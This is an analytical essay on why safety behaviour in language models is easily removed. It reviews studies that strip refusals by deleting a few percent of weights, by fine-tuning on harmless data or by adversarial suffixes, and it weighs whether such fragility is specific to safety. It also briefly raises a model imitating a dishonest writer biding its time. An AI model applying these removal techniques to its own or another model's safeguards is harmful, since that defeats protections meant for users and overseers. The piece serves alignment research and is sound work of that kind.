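# Is easily removed safety behavior a sign of weak alignment, or of post-training in general?

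## How safety behavior is added, and why its fragility is disputed

Large language models write text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Their developers also train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or with building a weapon. In the research literature, "safety behavior" mostly means refusing harmful requests, which is much narrower than having good aims. A small edit to the model, or a short round of extra training on harmless material, can remove most of this behavior while leaving other abilities largely intact. Some researchers read this as a sign that the models' alignment (the fit between how they behave and what their developers intend) is weak. The objection is that any habit learned in the same late stage of training, such as frequent use of bullet points, might be just as easy to remove.

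### From base model to assistant

A model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers it uses to compute a prediction from an input. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the output by some measure. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the measure is how well the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the process for one family of open models, which went through ordinary pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and then two much shorter stages on selected and longer texts. The model produced by these stages is called a base model.

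A base model continues the text it is given, so it may not answer a question. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, as if extending a quiz. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, gets it to reply that the capital is Paris.

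Post-training comes in three kinds. In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to imitate example answers, still by predicting the next token. Preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same request, one better and one worse, and makes the better one more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and the weights shift toward whatever scored well. (The borders are loose. Lambert counts reinforcement learning on human preferences under the second kind.)

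Suppose someone types, "Write a text message that will trick my grandmother into telling me her bank PIN." The base model may write the message, or it may continue the text as if it were a forum post and add replies. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on similar requests followed by refusals, until "I can't help with that" becomes the likely continuation. Preference optimization compares a refusal with a compliant answer and makes the refusal more probable relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several replies, and the ones that refuse get higher scores. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning for safety on a small model, Qwen3-4B. Its evaluation sensibly tracks the refusal rate separately from safety, since a model that refuses every request would be safe but of no use.

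In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) measured safety after these stages in the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3. They used SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model ought to refuse, and an automated judge. The judge marked 39.0 percent of the base model's answers as unsafe, compared with 3.0 percent after supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimization raised the figure again, and after reinforcement learning it was 3.9 percent. Nearly all of the improvement came in the first stage of post-training, at least in this model.

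Not all of the base model's answers were unsafe, though. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports that models with pretraining alone already refuse between 15 and 48 percent of harmful queries, and off-topic answers from a base model also count as not unsafe. Not all post-training makes a model safer. Latif and colleagues also tested a version of Olmo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on general prompts, and 55.7 percent of its answers were unsafe, a higher share than the base model's.

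Post-training is brief next to pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 spent about 47 days in the pretraining stages and about 9 in post-training. Safety is a small part of post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs. Two safety collections, WildJailbreak and CoCoNot, supply about 61,000 of the examples (3 percent) and just under 15,000 of the pairs (10 percent).

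Many users then train the finished assistant a bit more on their own data, such as medical questions or computer code. Refusals tend to disappear during this further fine-tuning.

### Sparse changes and low-rank changes

The difference between a model's weights before and after a stage of training is that stage's update. Researchers call updates "small" in two senses, which are easy to run together. Weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. A sparse change alters only a small share of the entries. A low-rank change consists of few independent directions, however many entries it alters. Here are two possible changes to a matrix of sixteen weights:

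$$S=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0&0\\0&-1&0&0\\0&0&3&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad L=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&1&-1\\4&2&2&-2\\-2&-1&-1&1\\6&3&3&-3\end{pmatrix}$$

$S$ changes four of the sixteen weights, so it is fairly sparse. But no row of $S$ is a combination of the others, so its rank is four, the highest possible. $L$ changes all sixteen weights, but every row is a multiple of the first, so its rank is one. Eight numbers therefore specify $L$: the row $(2, 1, 1, -1)$ and the multipliers $1, 2, -1, 3$.

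At this size the saving is trivial. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size that occurs in OpenAI's GPT-3, a full change has about 151 million entries and a rank-one change takes 24,576 numbers. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, turned this into a training method, the low-rank adapter. They freeze the original matrix $W_0$ and train only an added product $BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide, so that the model runs on

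$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

$B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model, and subtracting $BA$ afterwards restores the original. On GPT-3, the method cut the number of trained weights by a factor of up to 10,000, and a rank of one or two could be enough. The tasks, such as summarizing conversations and turning questions into database queries, were unrelated to safety.

Hu and colleagues showed that a low-rank change to a model's weights can be enough to fine-tune it, but this doesn't show that fine-tuning in general makes low-rank changes. The weights that a behavior depends on may also differ from the weights that training changed. Researchers find the weights a behavior depends on by deleting some and observing what breaks. They find what training changed by subtracting the weights before training from the weights after it.

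### The argument from fragility

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gives a current statement of the view that post-training alignment is shallow, and lists the usual evidence: fine-tuning on very few examples undoes it, it acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer, and a small fraction of neurons is enough to carry it. The further step, from there to a worry about more capable models, tends to stay implicit. Pieced together from several papers, the whole argument goes roughly like this:

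1. Safety behavior depends on a small share of a model's weights, about 3 percent in the models that Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, examined.
2. It is easily lost. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, started from models with an attack success rate near zero (the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing). After further fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the rate rose to as much as 85.7 percent.
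3. Other abilities come through the same treatment with little damage. So the model holds its safety behavior more weakly than what it has properly learned.
4. Safety behavior is a fair sample of alignment as a whole. So alignment is weak.
5. Capability grows as developers add weights and pretraining data, while the hold of alignment does not grow with it and may loosen. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found that the tendency of post-trained models to revert toward their pretraining behavior increases with model size and with the amount of pretraining data.
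6. So alignment may fall behind capability.

Premises 1 and 2 report measurements. Premise 4 does not follow from the premises before it, because refusing is only one of the things developers want from an aligned model, and it may be an unusually simple one. In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2026) describe it as a yes-or-no choice between fulfilling and refusing a request, which safety training adds to a model that can already do what the user asks. If they are right, it is not very surprising that a few neurons are enough for refusal, and the finding may not apply to other traits, such as honesty or a model's aims.

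### What the objection attacks

The objection applies only to premise 3, the comparison with other abilities. Wei and colleagues checked that a model kept its usefulness by measuring its accuracy on six standard tests of skills such as reading comprehension and common sense. Those tests draw mostly on what the model learned from trillions of tokens of pretraining, whereas it learned to refuse at the end of training, from far fewer examples. The behaviors being compared therefore differ both in what they are about and in how late and how briefly the model learned them, but the argument depends on attributing the whole difference in fragility to safety. A fairer comparison would be with other behaviors learned late, such as a preferred format, a cheerful persona, or the habit of following instructions to the letter.

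Some evidence suggests that further fine-tuning also weakens post-trained habits unrelated to safety. *CapTrack* (2026) reports that after further instruction tuning, Llama models used bullets, tables and similar formatting 41 percent less, Gemma models 47 percent less, and Qwen models only 7 percent less. In *InstructReplay* (2026), fine-tuning on short factual answers cut scores on tests that require a written answer by 35 points on average, while scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test stayed within three points. In premise 3, the same lopsided pattern counts against safety. But the models weren't trained equally on formatting and refusals, so we can't use these figures to determine which is more fragile.

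Guo and colleagues get closer to a like-for-like test. Their control is a model they fine-tuned on science questions, so both sides of the comparison had late training. Its accuracy fell by only about 10 percent after the 100 harmless examples. But a base model already knows a fair amount of school science, so fine-tuning on it adds little that further training could remove.

The objection also has a limit, because training that comes late can still change a model substantially. According to a well-known conjecture, the superficial alignment hypothesis, models acquire nearly all their knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment only teaches them which format to use. Lambert thinks this is wrong for modern recipes, because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning, and its scores then rise on a range of reasoning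 tests. Reinforcement learning took only about 5 percent of the total compute for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, but Lambert reports that the share has been growing quickly since. So the objection has to be about post-training that is similar in amount and method. Even if it succeeds, refusals remain as easy to remove as before, but it changes what their removal is evidence of.

### Four accounts of the fragility

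To test any of this, researchers need a control behavior, unrelated to safety, that they train and test in the same way as the refusals. They also need a common scale for the two behaviors, which is retention, the share of post-training's effect that remains after a given amount of further fine-tuning. If post-training reduces unsafe answers from 39 to 3 percent and further fine-tuning raises them to 21 percent, 18 points of the 36-point reduction remain, so retention is 50 percent.

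Now imagine that a developer teaches one base model to refuse harmful requests and also to answer every cooking question in rhyme, with equal numbers of examples in the same run, and then fine-tunes it further on school mathematics. Four accounts of the fragility are in play:

- The safety-specific account is that safety is more fragile than other behaviors trained equally late and equally long, so the refusals should mostly disappear while the rhymes stay.
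- According to the general account, safety is as fragile as anything else that comparable post-training adds, and refusals and rhymes should fade at about the same rate.
- The response-form account puts the fragility down to the kind of answer trained, whatever its topic: a stock reply to cooking questions ("The kitchen is closed today") should vanish as fast as a stock refusal, and refusals that discuss the particular request should last longer.
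- On the opposition account, refusals go because ordinary further fine-tuning rewards answering, which pushes directly against them, so they should survive much better if the mathematics data included many unsolvable problems that the model rightly declines.

Guo and colleagues argue for the safety-specific account. Ji and colleagues fit best under the general one, because in their theory the damage to what a model learned from a dataset depends on the dataset's size and not on its subject. Their theory supports premise 5 of the fragility argument, but through a mechanism that has nothing to do with safety. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, likewise describe the loss of safety as catastrophic forgetting, the standard term for new training overwriting old. The response-form account comes from Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), who found in *When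 Safety Becomes An Outlier* that models learn a fixed refusal in much the same way as an arbitrary fixed sentence.

According to a narrow version of the opposition account, safety is lost because of a few unusual training examples whose effect on the weights conflicts with it. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the least conflicting examples, the most conflicting ones and a random selection, and safety collapsed to a similar degree each time. This is strong evidence against the narrow version but much weaker evidence against the broad one, because their harmless data contained no refusals, so every example in every selection trained the model to answer.

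The rhyming experiment would not settle the matter by itself. If the refusals vanished and the rhymes stayed, that would be evidence against the general account, but the other three accounts all predict this result, because rhymes are not about safety, they differ from one question to the next, and nothing in a mathematics exercise discourages rhyming.

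## How safety was located in a small share of the weights

The figure of about 3 percent comes from an experiment that Wei and colleagues ran on the 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 chat, an assistant from Meta. They picked it because its weights are public and Meta had trained it heavily for safety. Finding the weights behind refusals is hard because a model also uses general abilities to refuse. To turn down a request for five steps to commit fraud, it has to understand the request, and deleting the weights it needs for that would ruin its other answers too. Wei and colleagues therefore looked for weights that matter for refusing and little else.

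### The search

They used two sets of examples. The first pairs harmful requests with refusals, which they collected from the 7-billion-weight model itself. The second pairs ordinary instructions with answers and comes from Alpaca, a public collection, minus anything related to safety. On each set, every weight gets a score:

$$I(W_{ij})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left|\,W_{ij}\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|$$

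$W_{ij}$ is the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ of a matrix, $D$ is the set of examples, and $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the loss on example $x$, which is high when the model gives the example's response a low probability. The derivative is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Setting a weight to zero changes it by its own size, so multiplying the weight by the derivative estimates how much the loss would change. A weight of 0.5 with a derivative of 1.8 scores 0.9. The score averages absolute values, so a weight that helps on some examples and hurts on others still scores high.

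The second step is the set difference. In each row of each matrix, Wei and colleagues list the top-scoring weights for refusals and the top-scoring weights for general instructions, and they keep the weights that appear only on the first list. Here is a row of ten weights with invented scores:

| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal score | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
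| Instruction score | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

If each list holds three weights, the refusal list is 1, 6 and 3, and the instruction list is 7, 1 and 4. Only weights 3 and 6 are on the refusal list but not the instruction list. Weight 1 is excluded, even though it has the highest refusal score in the row, because general instructions also depend on it.

Wei and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a single weight. The word usually means a unit with thousands of incoming weights in a model of this size, so their 3 percent figure is easy to misread. It is a share of single weights, about 200 million of them in the smaller model.

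They also ran a low-rank version of the search. For each weight matrix, it finds the output directions that matter most on the refusal examples, then removes the part of those directions that lies outside the ones that matter for general instructions.

### What deletion did to Llama 2

When Wei and colleagues set 2.4 percent of the smaller model's weights to zero, its attack success rate rose from about zero to 92 percent on 100 harmful requests that they had not used to score the weights. The larger model's rate reached 96 percent after they set 1.7 percent of its weights to zero.

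The headline figures of 3 percent of weights and 2.5 percent of ranks are ceilings that Wei and colleagues set on their search. They tried many combinations of list lengths and tabulated the most effective ones below the ceiling. Removing that much was enough to undo the safety behavior, but the figures don't measure how much of the model safety occupies. How much is enough also depends on the test. After losing under 1 percent of its weights, the smaller model still refused most plain requests (attack success was between 6 and 21 percent), but it nearly always complied when a request came with an adversarial suffix, a string of text that an attacker has optimized to defeat refusals.

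The model kept most of its utility, but it lost more than the raw accuracy figures suggest. Average accuracy on the six ability tests fell from 58 percent to about 51. Blind guessing would average 37.5 percent, because three of the tests offer two possible answers and the other three normally offer four. The model therefore lost about a third of its advantage over guessing, which is still much less than the loss of nearly all its refusals. The low-rank version reduced both accuracy and refusals less. In the smaller model, it left accuracy almost unchanged and raised attack success on plain requests to only about 70 percent.

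Another weakness is that Wei and colleagues count any response without one of the usual refusal phrases as a successful attack, even if it is garbled. This could inflate the result somewhat, but it probably doesn't overturn it, because with accuracy at 51 percent the model was clearly still working.

The basic result replicates. In *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, Karamat and Chamon (2026) repeated the set difference on the smaller model and got 91 percent attack success from 2.95 percent of the weights. Accuracy on a different set of tests fell from 52.2 to 47.1 percent.

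Wei and colleagues did not run an obvious control at the 3 percent level, which is to delete the same number of weights at random. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on newer models, adding noise to weights instead of deleting them. Across four models, adding noise to up to 5 percent of the weights at random raised attack success by three points at most. In the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, adding noise to a random 1 percent raised attack success from 15.3 to 15.6 percent, while adding it to the top 1 percent by Wei and colleagues' score raised attack success to 37.6 percent. Choosing the weights by Qi, Wu and colleagues' own score, which uses a second model to judge how safe the answers are, raised it to 59.1 percent.

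The scores therefore find weights that matter for refusing. But Qi and colleagues did not subtract the weights needed for general instructions, so their experiment doesn't show whether the weights matter only for refusing. One of their four models was a base model, Qwen2.5-14B, which already gave unsafe answers to 55.1 percent of the harmful requests. Disturbing the 1 percent of weights ranked highest by their score raised this to 78.5 percent. If a base model's limited safety can also depend on a few weights, then such dependence is not specific to post-training. However, this is only one model, and the same test with Wei and colleagues' score changed the figure by less than a percentage point.

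### How much refusing shares with everything else

In the variants that Wei and colleagues tabulate for the smaller model, the subtraction removed roughly 40 to 70 percent of the refusal list. The lists cover less than a tenth of each row, so unrelated lists would share less than a tenth of their entries. When Wei and colleagues deleted the top refusal weights without subtracting anything, accuracy dropped to about 35 percent, no better than guessing. Removing only the most important direction for refusals from each matrix had almost the same effect.

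They measured the overlap in each layer with the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights on both lists divided by the number on at least one. In the row of ten above, one weight is on both lists and five are on at least one, so the index is 0.2. Overlap was higher in the attention layers, which carry information from one position in the text to another, than in the MLP layers, which process each position separately. The low-rank comparison showed the same pattern. Refusing therefore seems easier to separate from general ability in the MLP layers, though never completely.

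The search finds only some of the same weights when the harmful requests change. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, ran it on four models with ten different sets of harmful requests. Of the weights that appeared in any of the ten regions, between 28 and 46 percent appeared in all ten, depending on the model and the list length. Subtracting the weights for general instructions lowered this to between 15 and 26 percent.

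Requiring a weight to appear in all ten regions is a strict test, and ten random selections of this size would share almost no weights, so the regions do seem to have a common core. But a good part of each region depends on which requests the researchers used. When Li and colleagues restricted each set to one kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, sets with more similar content tended to give more similar regions. So it's misleading to speak of "the" 3 percent of a model's weights that is responsible for its safety.

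### Freezing the located weights

Wei and colleagues suggest that further fine-tuning may destroy safety so easily partly because these weights are so sparse. They tested this idea by freezing the weights, which prevents training from changing them. If fine-tuning removes refusals by overwriting these weights, freezing them should protect the refusals.

Freezing the weights that scored highest for safety mostly didn't stop fine-tuning from removing the safety behavior. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, attack success was 94 percent with nothing frozen, 94 percent with the top 48 percent of weights frozen, and 89 percent with the top 67 percent frozen. Freezing helped only when the fine-tuning was very light. With 10 examples, attack success was 53 percent with nothing frozen, 34 percent with 48 percent frozen, and 23 percent with 67 percent frozen. Wei and colleagues think that fine-tuning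 may create new pathways around the old safety mechanism.

Fine-tuning removed the refusals without changing the weights they had depended on. The small share of weights therefore doesn't explain in any simple way why safety is easily lost, which separates the first two premises of the argument from fragility.

Li and Kim report better luck with freezing. If refusing is the simple yes-or-no choice that their Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis describes, with a few stock replies attached, a small number of units should be enough for it. To look for them, they scored whole neurons and channels, on the same two kinds of data, and sorted them into four kinds. In the smaller Llama 2 the shares were:

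- safety-critical units, which matter for safety only: 1.3 percent;
- utility-critical units, which matter for general ability only: 13.3 percent;
- complex units, which matter for both: about 70.6 percent;
- redundant units, which matter for neither: 14.8 percent.

Deleting the safety-critical units cut accuracy by only 1.3 points. Attack success rose from 18 to 84 percent without a system prompt (the standing instructions that usually come before a conversation), but only from 3 to 19 percent with one. Some of the refusal behavior evidently survived the deletion but depended on the system prompt.

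Li and Kim then fine-tuned the model on Alpaca. Attack success rose from 0.2 percent to 5.3 percent with nothing frozen, to 3.0 percent with the safety-critical units and the most important complex units frozen, and to 2.1 percent with all units of both kinds frozen. When they fine-tuned Llama 3 on Dolly, another instruction dataset, attack success rose from 1.5 percent to 61, 51 and 41 percent under the same three conditions.

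The disagreement with Wei and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Both papers found that freezing slows the loss of safety behavior but doesn't stop it. The fine-tuning also differed greatly in severity, since the unprotected Llama 2 ended at 5.3 percent in one experiment and 94 percent in the other. The best protection in Llama 2 required freezing more than 70 percent of the units, which is too many to count as a small safety mechanism.

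### What the search left uncompared

None of this yet shows that safety is unusual among post-trained behaviors. Wei and colleagues note that their method applies to other behaviors, but they applied it only to refusing and following general instructions.

The method is also designed to find separable weights. The set difference excludes every weight with a high score on general instructions, so it's not surprising that deleting the remaining weights does limited damage to general ability. The method doesn't guarantee that deleting them will remove nearly all refusals, so that result is a real finding about refusals, but this experiment doesn't show whether it is specific to them. If a model were trained to answer cooking questions in rhyme, the same search would find a set of weights for rhyming, unless the top-scoring weights for rhyming and general instructions were the same, and deleting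 that set might well end the rhymes. This is a real possibility because other researchers have found sparse or low-rank parts behind several unrelated trained behaviors. Running the same search on a control behavior would test it directly.

The ability tests have a related gap, since they draw mostly on pretraining. A model that had lost its formatting, its tone and half its other assistant habits along with its refusals could still do well on them, and would be recorded as having lost its safety and kept its utility. The Alpaca answers do reflect post-trained habits, so the subtraction should protect some of the weights behind them, but Wei and colleagues didn't test those habits after the deletion. Li and Kim used the same kinds of data and the same six tests, so their 1.3 percent figure has the same gap.

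It's unclear whether the located weights govern safety or just how an answer starts. Wei and colleagues repeated the search using only the opening judgment of each refusal, such as "I am sorry", instead of the full text, and the weights they located worked about as well. This is what one would expect if many of the weights the search finds produce a stock opening, as the response-form account holds. But it would also happen if the decision to refuse is complete by the first few words, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

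One experiment by Li and Kim is close to a control, though they didn't intend it as one. They trained only a fifth of the first-generation Llama base model with 7 billion weights, using redundant units, to follow instructions. It scored 3.5 on the first turn of a conversation test, compared with 2.83 for a model trained in full. Because the training was in general instruction following, the result more directly suggests that ordinary post-training fits into a small part of a model, although Li and Kim offer it as support for the idea that safety needs few units.

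### The directions of the post-training update

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied what post-training changed rather than what refusals depend on. For each of five models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 1B, and Qwen 2.5 in three sizes), they subtracted the base model's weights ($W_0$) from the assistant's ($W_A$) to get the post-training update, $\Delta_A = W_A - W_0$. They then used a standard decomposition to break each matrix of the update into rank-one pieces, ordered by how much of the change they account for. The first $k$ pieces give the top $k$ directions. Some defenses against the loss of safety assume that safety is encoded in these directions.

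To test the assumption, Ponkshe and colleagues trained each assistant further in two ways, on 20,000 mathematics problems or on 4,000 harmful answers. From the resulting update $\Delta_T$ they kept only the part that lies in the chosen directions:

$$W = W_A + P_k\,\Delta_T,\qquad P_k = U_kU_k^\top,$$

where the columns of $U_k$ are the directions and $P_k$ discards everything outside them. If the top directions were specifically about safety, harmful training should work much better inside them than inside other directions, while for mathematics it should make no difference.

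The other directions come from two controls. One picks $k$ directions at random from the same post-training update, and the other takes them from a matrix of random numbers. The first control is more informative because it keeps everything about the update except the ranking of its directions.

The amount of later training that fell inside the directions was the same in all three cases and grew with $k$, so neither mathematics nor harmful training concentrates in the top directions. Their effects on behavior did not follow this pattern. The table, calculated from the reported scores, shows how much of each kind of training's effect remained when half of the directions were kept. Accuracy on school mathematics problems measures the effect of the useful training, and a harmfulness rating from 1 to 5 measures that of the harmful training.

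| Model | Mathematics: top directions | Random pick from update | Random matrix | Harmful: top directions | Random pick from update | Random matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 50% | 50% | 52% | 21% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52% | 43% | 39% | 56% | 45% | 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 43% | 69% | 43% | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 27% | 49% | 22% | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29% | 0% | 14% | 44% | 28% | 22% |

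The top directions beat both controls in every model, for mathematics as well as for harm. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training along these directions has a large effect on a model, and that the directions are not specific to safety.

The evidence supports the second half of this better than it supports their further claim that the directions amplify both kinds of training equally. In Llama 2, the top directions kept about 30 points more of the harmful effect than the controls did, but only 10 points more of the mathematical effect. Most of the other models also show a larger difference for harm. The mathematics figures are rough, since one point of accuracy in the largest Qwen model equals 14 points in the table, but rounding alone can't easily explain this pattern.

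One explanation is that the top directions contain something about safety, mixed in with much else. Another is that harmful training reverses something post-training put there, whereas mathematics training mostly builds on skills from pretraining. If the second is right, training a model to stop using bullet points might show the same tilt. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't test reversing any other post-trained behavior.

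Ponkshe and colleagues also tried the opposite operation. They trained the models on a mixture of 80 percent mathematics and 20 percent harmful answers, then removed the part of the update in the top directions to see whether this would remove the harmful behavior but preserve mathematical ability. Both declined together. Removing the top directions reduced mathematical ability more than removing random ones did, with no clear extra reduction in harm.

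### Do harmful training and safety training share directions?

Perhaps safety lives in some other set of directions, outside the top ones. In that case, one would expect post-training and harmful training to have an unusual amount in common, since one installs refusals and the other takes them out. Ponkshe and colleagues compared updates in pairs with a measure they call mode subspace overlap:

$$\mathrm{MSO}(V,W;\eta)=\frac{\lVert Q_V^\top Q_W\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V,k_W)}$$

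$V$ and $W$ are two updates. The comparison uses just enough of each update's top directions to cover a share $\eta$ of its squared size, $k_V$ directions for $V$ and $k_W$ for $W$. These directions are the columns of $Q_V$ and $Q_W$, and the numerator is the sum of the squared entries of the two matrices' product. The result is 0 if the two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 if the smaller set lies entirely within the larger.

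Two random subspaces overlap by $\max(k_V,k_W)/d$ on average in a space of $d$ dimensions. Two random planes in three dimensions, for example, have an average overlap of 2/3, so the overlap of 1/2 between a floor and a wall, which share one line, is no higher than chance. For two subspaces of 100 directions each in 4,096 dimensions, the average is only about 2.4 percent.

All the pairs overlapped more than expected by chance, but the mathematics update and the harmful update overlapped most. The overlap between the harmful update and post-training was not the largest in any layer of the five models. The result also held when Ponkshe and colleagues made their own safe version of Llama 3.2 1B with preference optimization.

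One possible reason is that similar training runs move a model in similar directions whatever the data. The mathematics and harmful updates both start from the finished assistant and come from similar runs, while the post-training update starts from the base model and comes from Meta's or Alibaba's much larger run.

A second comparison is less open to this objection. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned base models on safe answers alone, so that the update would contain less besides safety, and found the largest overlap between the safety and mathematics updates. But this training added little safety, so the update is poorly suited to identifying the directions associated with safety. On the five-point harmfulness scale, the Llama 2 base model scored 4.27, their safety-tuned version 3.54, and Meta's own assistant 1.74.

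### Two different objects

Wei and colleagues found weights that matter for refusing and little else, but Ponkshe and colleagues found no directions that are similarly specific to safety. These results are compatible because Wei and colleagues studied what refusals depend on, while Ponkshe and colleagues studied what post-training changed. A weight that helps a model recognize fraud may be essential for refusing to assist with it, even if it dates from pretraining and post-training barely changed it. A weight that post-training changed a lot may instead affect formatting, such as the use of bullet points.

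The two studies also differ in how they treat what refusal shares with general ability. Wei and colleagues removed the shared part with a set difference and examined the remainder, whereas the top directions of the update still contain everything the model learned in post-training. The two sets of results agree quite well before that subtraction, since Wei and colleagues could not delete the top refusal weights without wrecking the model.

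A sparse set of weights also doesn't have to correspond to a few directions (the matrix $S$ earlier was sparse but had full rank), so a model could have safety-specific weights without having a low-rank safety-specific subspace.

The low-rank search by Wei and colleagues is harder to reconcile, because it found a few directions whose removal weakened refusals but barely changed accuracy. However, those directions come from the finished model's activity while it refuses, and Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such directions can control refusals in a given model. They doubt that the directions encode safety alone and stay the same when the model is trained further.

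To understand how further fine-tuning removes safety, it is probably more useful to study how post-training changed the weights than to study the weights that Wei and colleagues located. When they froze those weights, fine-tuning could still remove refusals by changing others.

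## Why late training leaves removable changes, and when it does not

Freezing the weights that refusals depend on did little to stop fine-tuning from removing the refusals. They may therefore be easy to remove because of how late training changes a model, regardless of which behavior it teaches. Several theories predict that late changes are easy to undo, but for different reasons. The comparison with other behaviors depends on whether the cause is the timing itself or something that usually accompanies late training, such as a small amount of data or a low learning rate (the size of each training step).

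### Wrappers

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, gave small models an ability, fine-tuned them on a task that appeared to replace it, and then looked for the old ability inside the models. In one experiment, a model learned to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. The letter was *a* in 99.9 percent of its training examples and *b* in the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count *b*'s in strings with exactly one more *b* than *a*, so it could get every answer right by counting the *a*'s as before and adding one.

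The fine-tuned model seems to have learned to compute $g(f(x))$, where $f$ is the old ability and $g$ adds one. Jain and colleagues call $g$ a wrapper, meaning a small, localized change on top of an ability that is still there. In models fine-tuned with a small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored correct counts of a, and accuracy on b fell accordingly. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity, could also still recover the number of a's.

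Next they trained the models back on the original task. They say the old ability revives after a few steps, but this describes some of the models better than others. Models pretrained a good deal on counting b recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. The model whose pretraining was 99.9 percent on a, where the wrapper shows most clearly, needed about 3,000. A comparison model that had previously learned only to count b took 4,500 steps to learn a, and needed a larger learning rate, so the hidden ability sped up relearning, but not enormously.

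The effect was stronger in language models that write children's stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned these models to stop using plot twists, and the most effective method cut twists to 12 percent of stories. Thirty steps of retraining brought them back to 44 or 56 percent, depending on the learning rate. A control model pretrained on stories without twists also started at 12 percent, but reached only 31 percent after 30 steps and 44 percent after 300.

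This explanation isn't specific to safety. If post-training puts a wrapper around a base model's readiness to answer, then removing refusals is easy for the same reason that restoring plot twists is easy. However, the reverse training used examples of the hidden ability, so it pushed directly against the wrapper, and mathematics problems don't obviously do that to refusals. The old ability also survived best when the fine-tuning was gentle, and with a larger learning rate the probes recovered less of it in some conditions. Brief, gentle training may therefore produce a wrapper at any stage, not just late in training.

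### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The superficial alignment hypothesis goes further than the wrapper result, holding that alignment teaches little besides a format. Its proposers drew the corollary that a rather small set of examples is enough to tune a base model. The forum post *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* disputes this corollary, objecting that the supporting results included no standard benchmark tests. It also argues that a small set of good answers can't rule out that the model is imitating a dishonest writer, because base models imitate many kinds of writers and a dishonest one biding their time would also give good answers.

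One reader replied that the hypothesis was never meant to rule anything out. The post partly concedes this, since the corollary does not define "sufficiently" and a model that responds safely 80 percent of the time might qualify. The post also leaves reinforcement learning from human feedback out of its argument. Given that exclusion and Lambert's point that reinforcement learning can add real reasoning skill, the hypothesis is most plausible for light supervised fine-tuning.

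Even there, the hypothesis doesn't explain fragility by itself. It is about how little training it takes to add a behavior, and a behavior that is quick to learn could still be hard to remove. Under the hypothesis, a refusal is also one format among others, so there is no reason to expect refusals to disappear sooner than bullet points.

### Elasticity

Ji and colleagues offer a theory of removal. They start from the equivalence between prediction and compression: a model that predicts a text well can be used to encode it in few bits, so a worse fit means a longer code. They idealize a language model as a compression scheme for three datasets together: a large one for pretraining ($D_1$), a smaller one for alignment ($D_2$) and a very small one for further fine-tuning ($D_3$). Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how badly the model compresses the first two, on a normalized scale. Their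 theorem is

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad l=\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}\ll 1,\qquad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}\gg 1,$$

with both derivatives positive. The symbol $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". As further fine-tuning grows, the fit to both datasets worsens, but the fit to the alignment data worsens about $k$ times as fast. (The printed definition of $\gamma$ subtracts the compression rate from a constant, so a rise would mean better compression, yet the text reads it as worse. The ratio between the two datasets is the same either way.)

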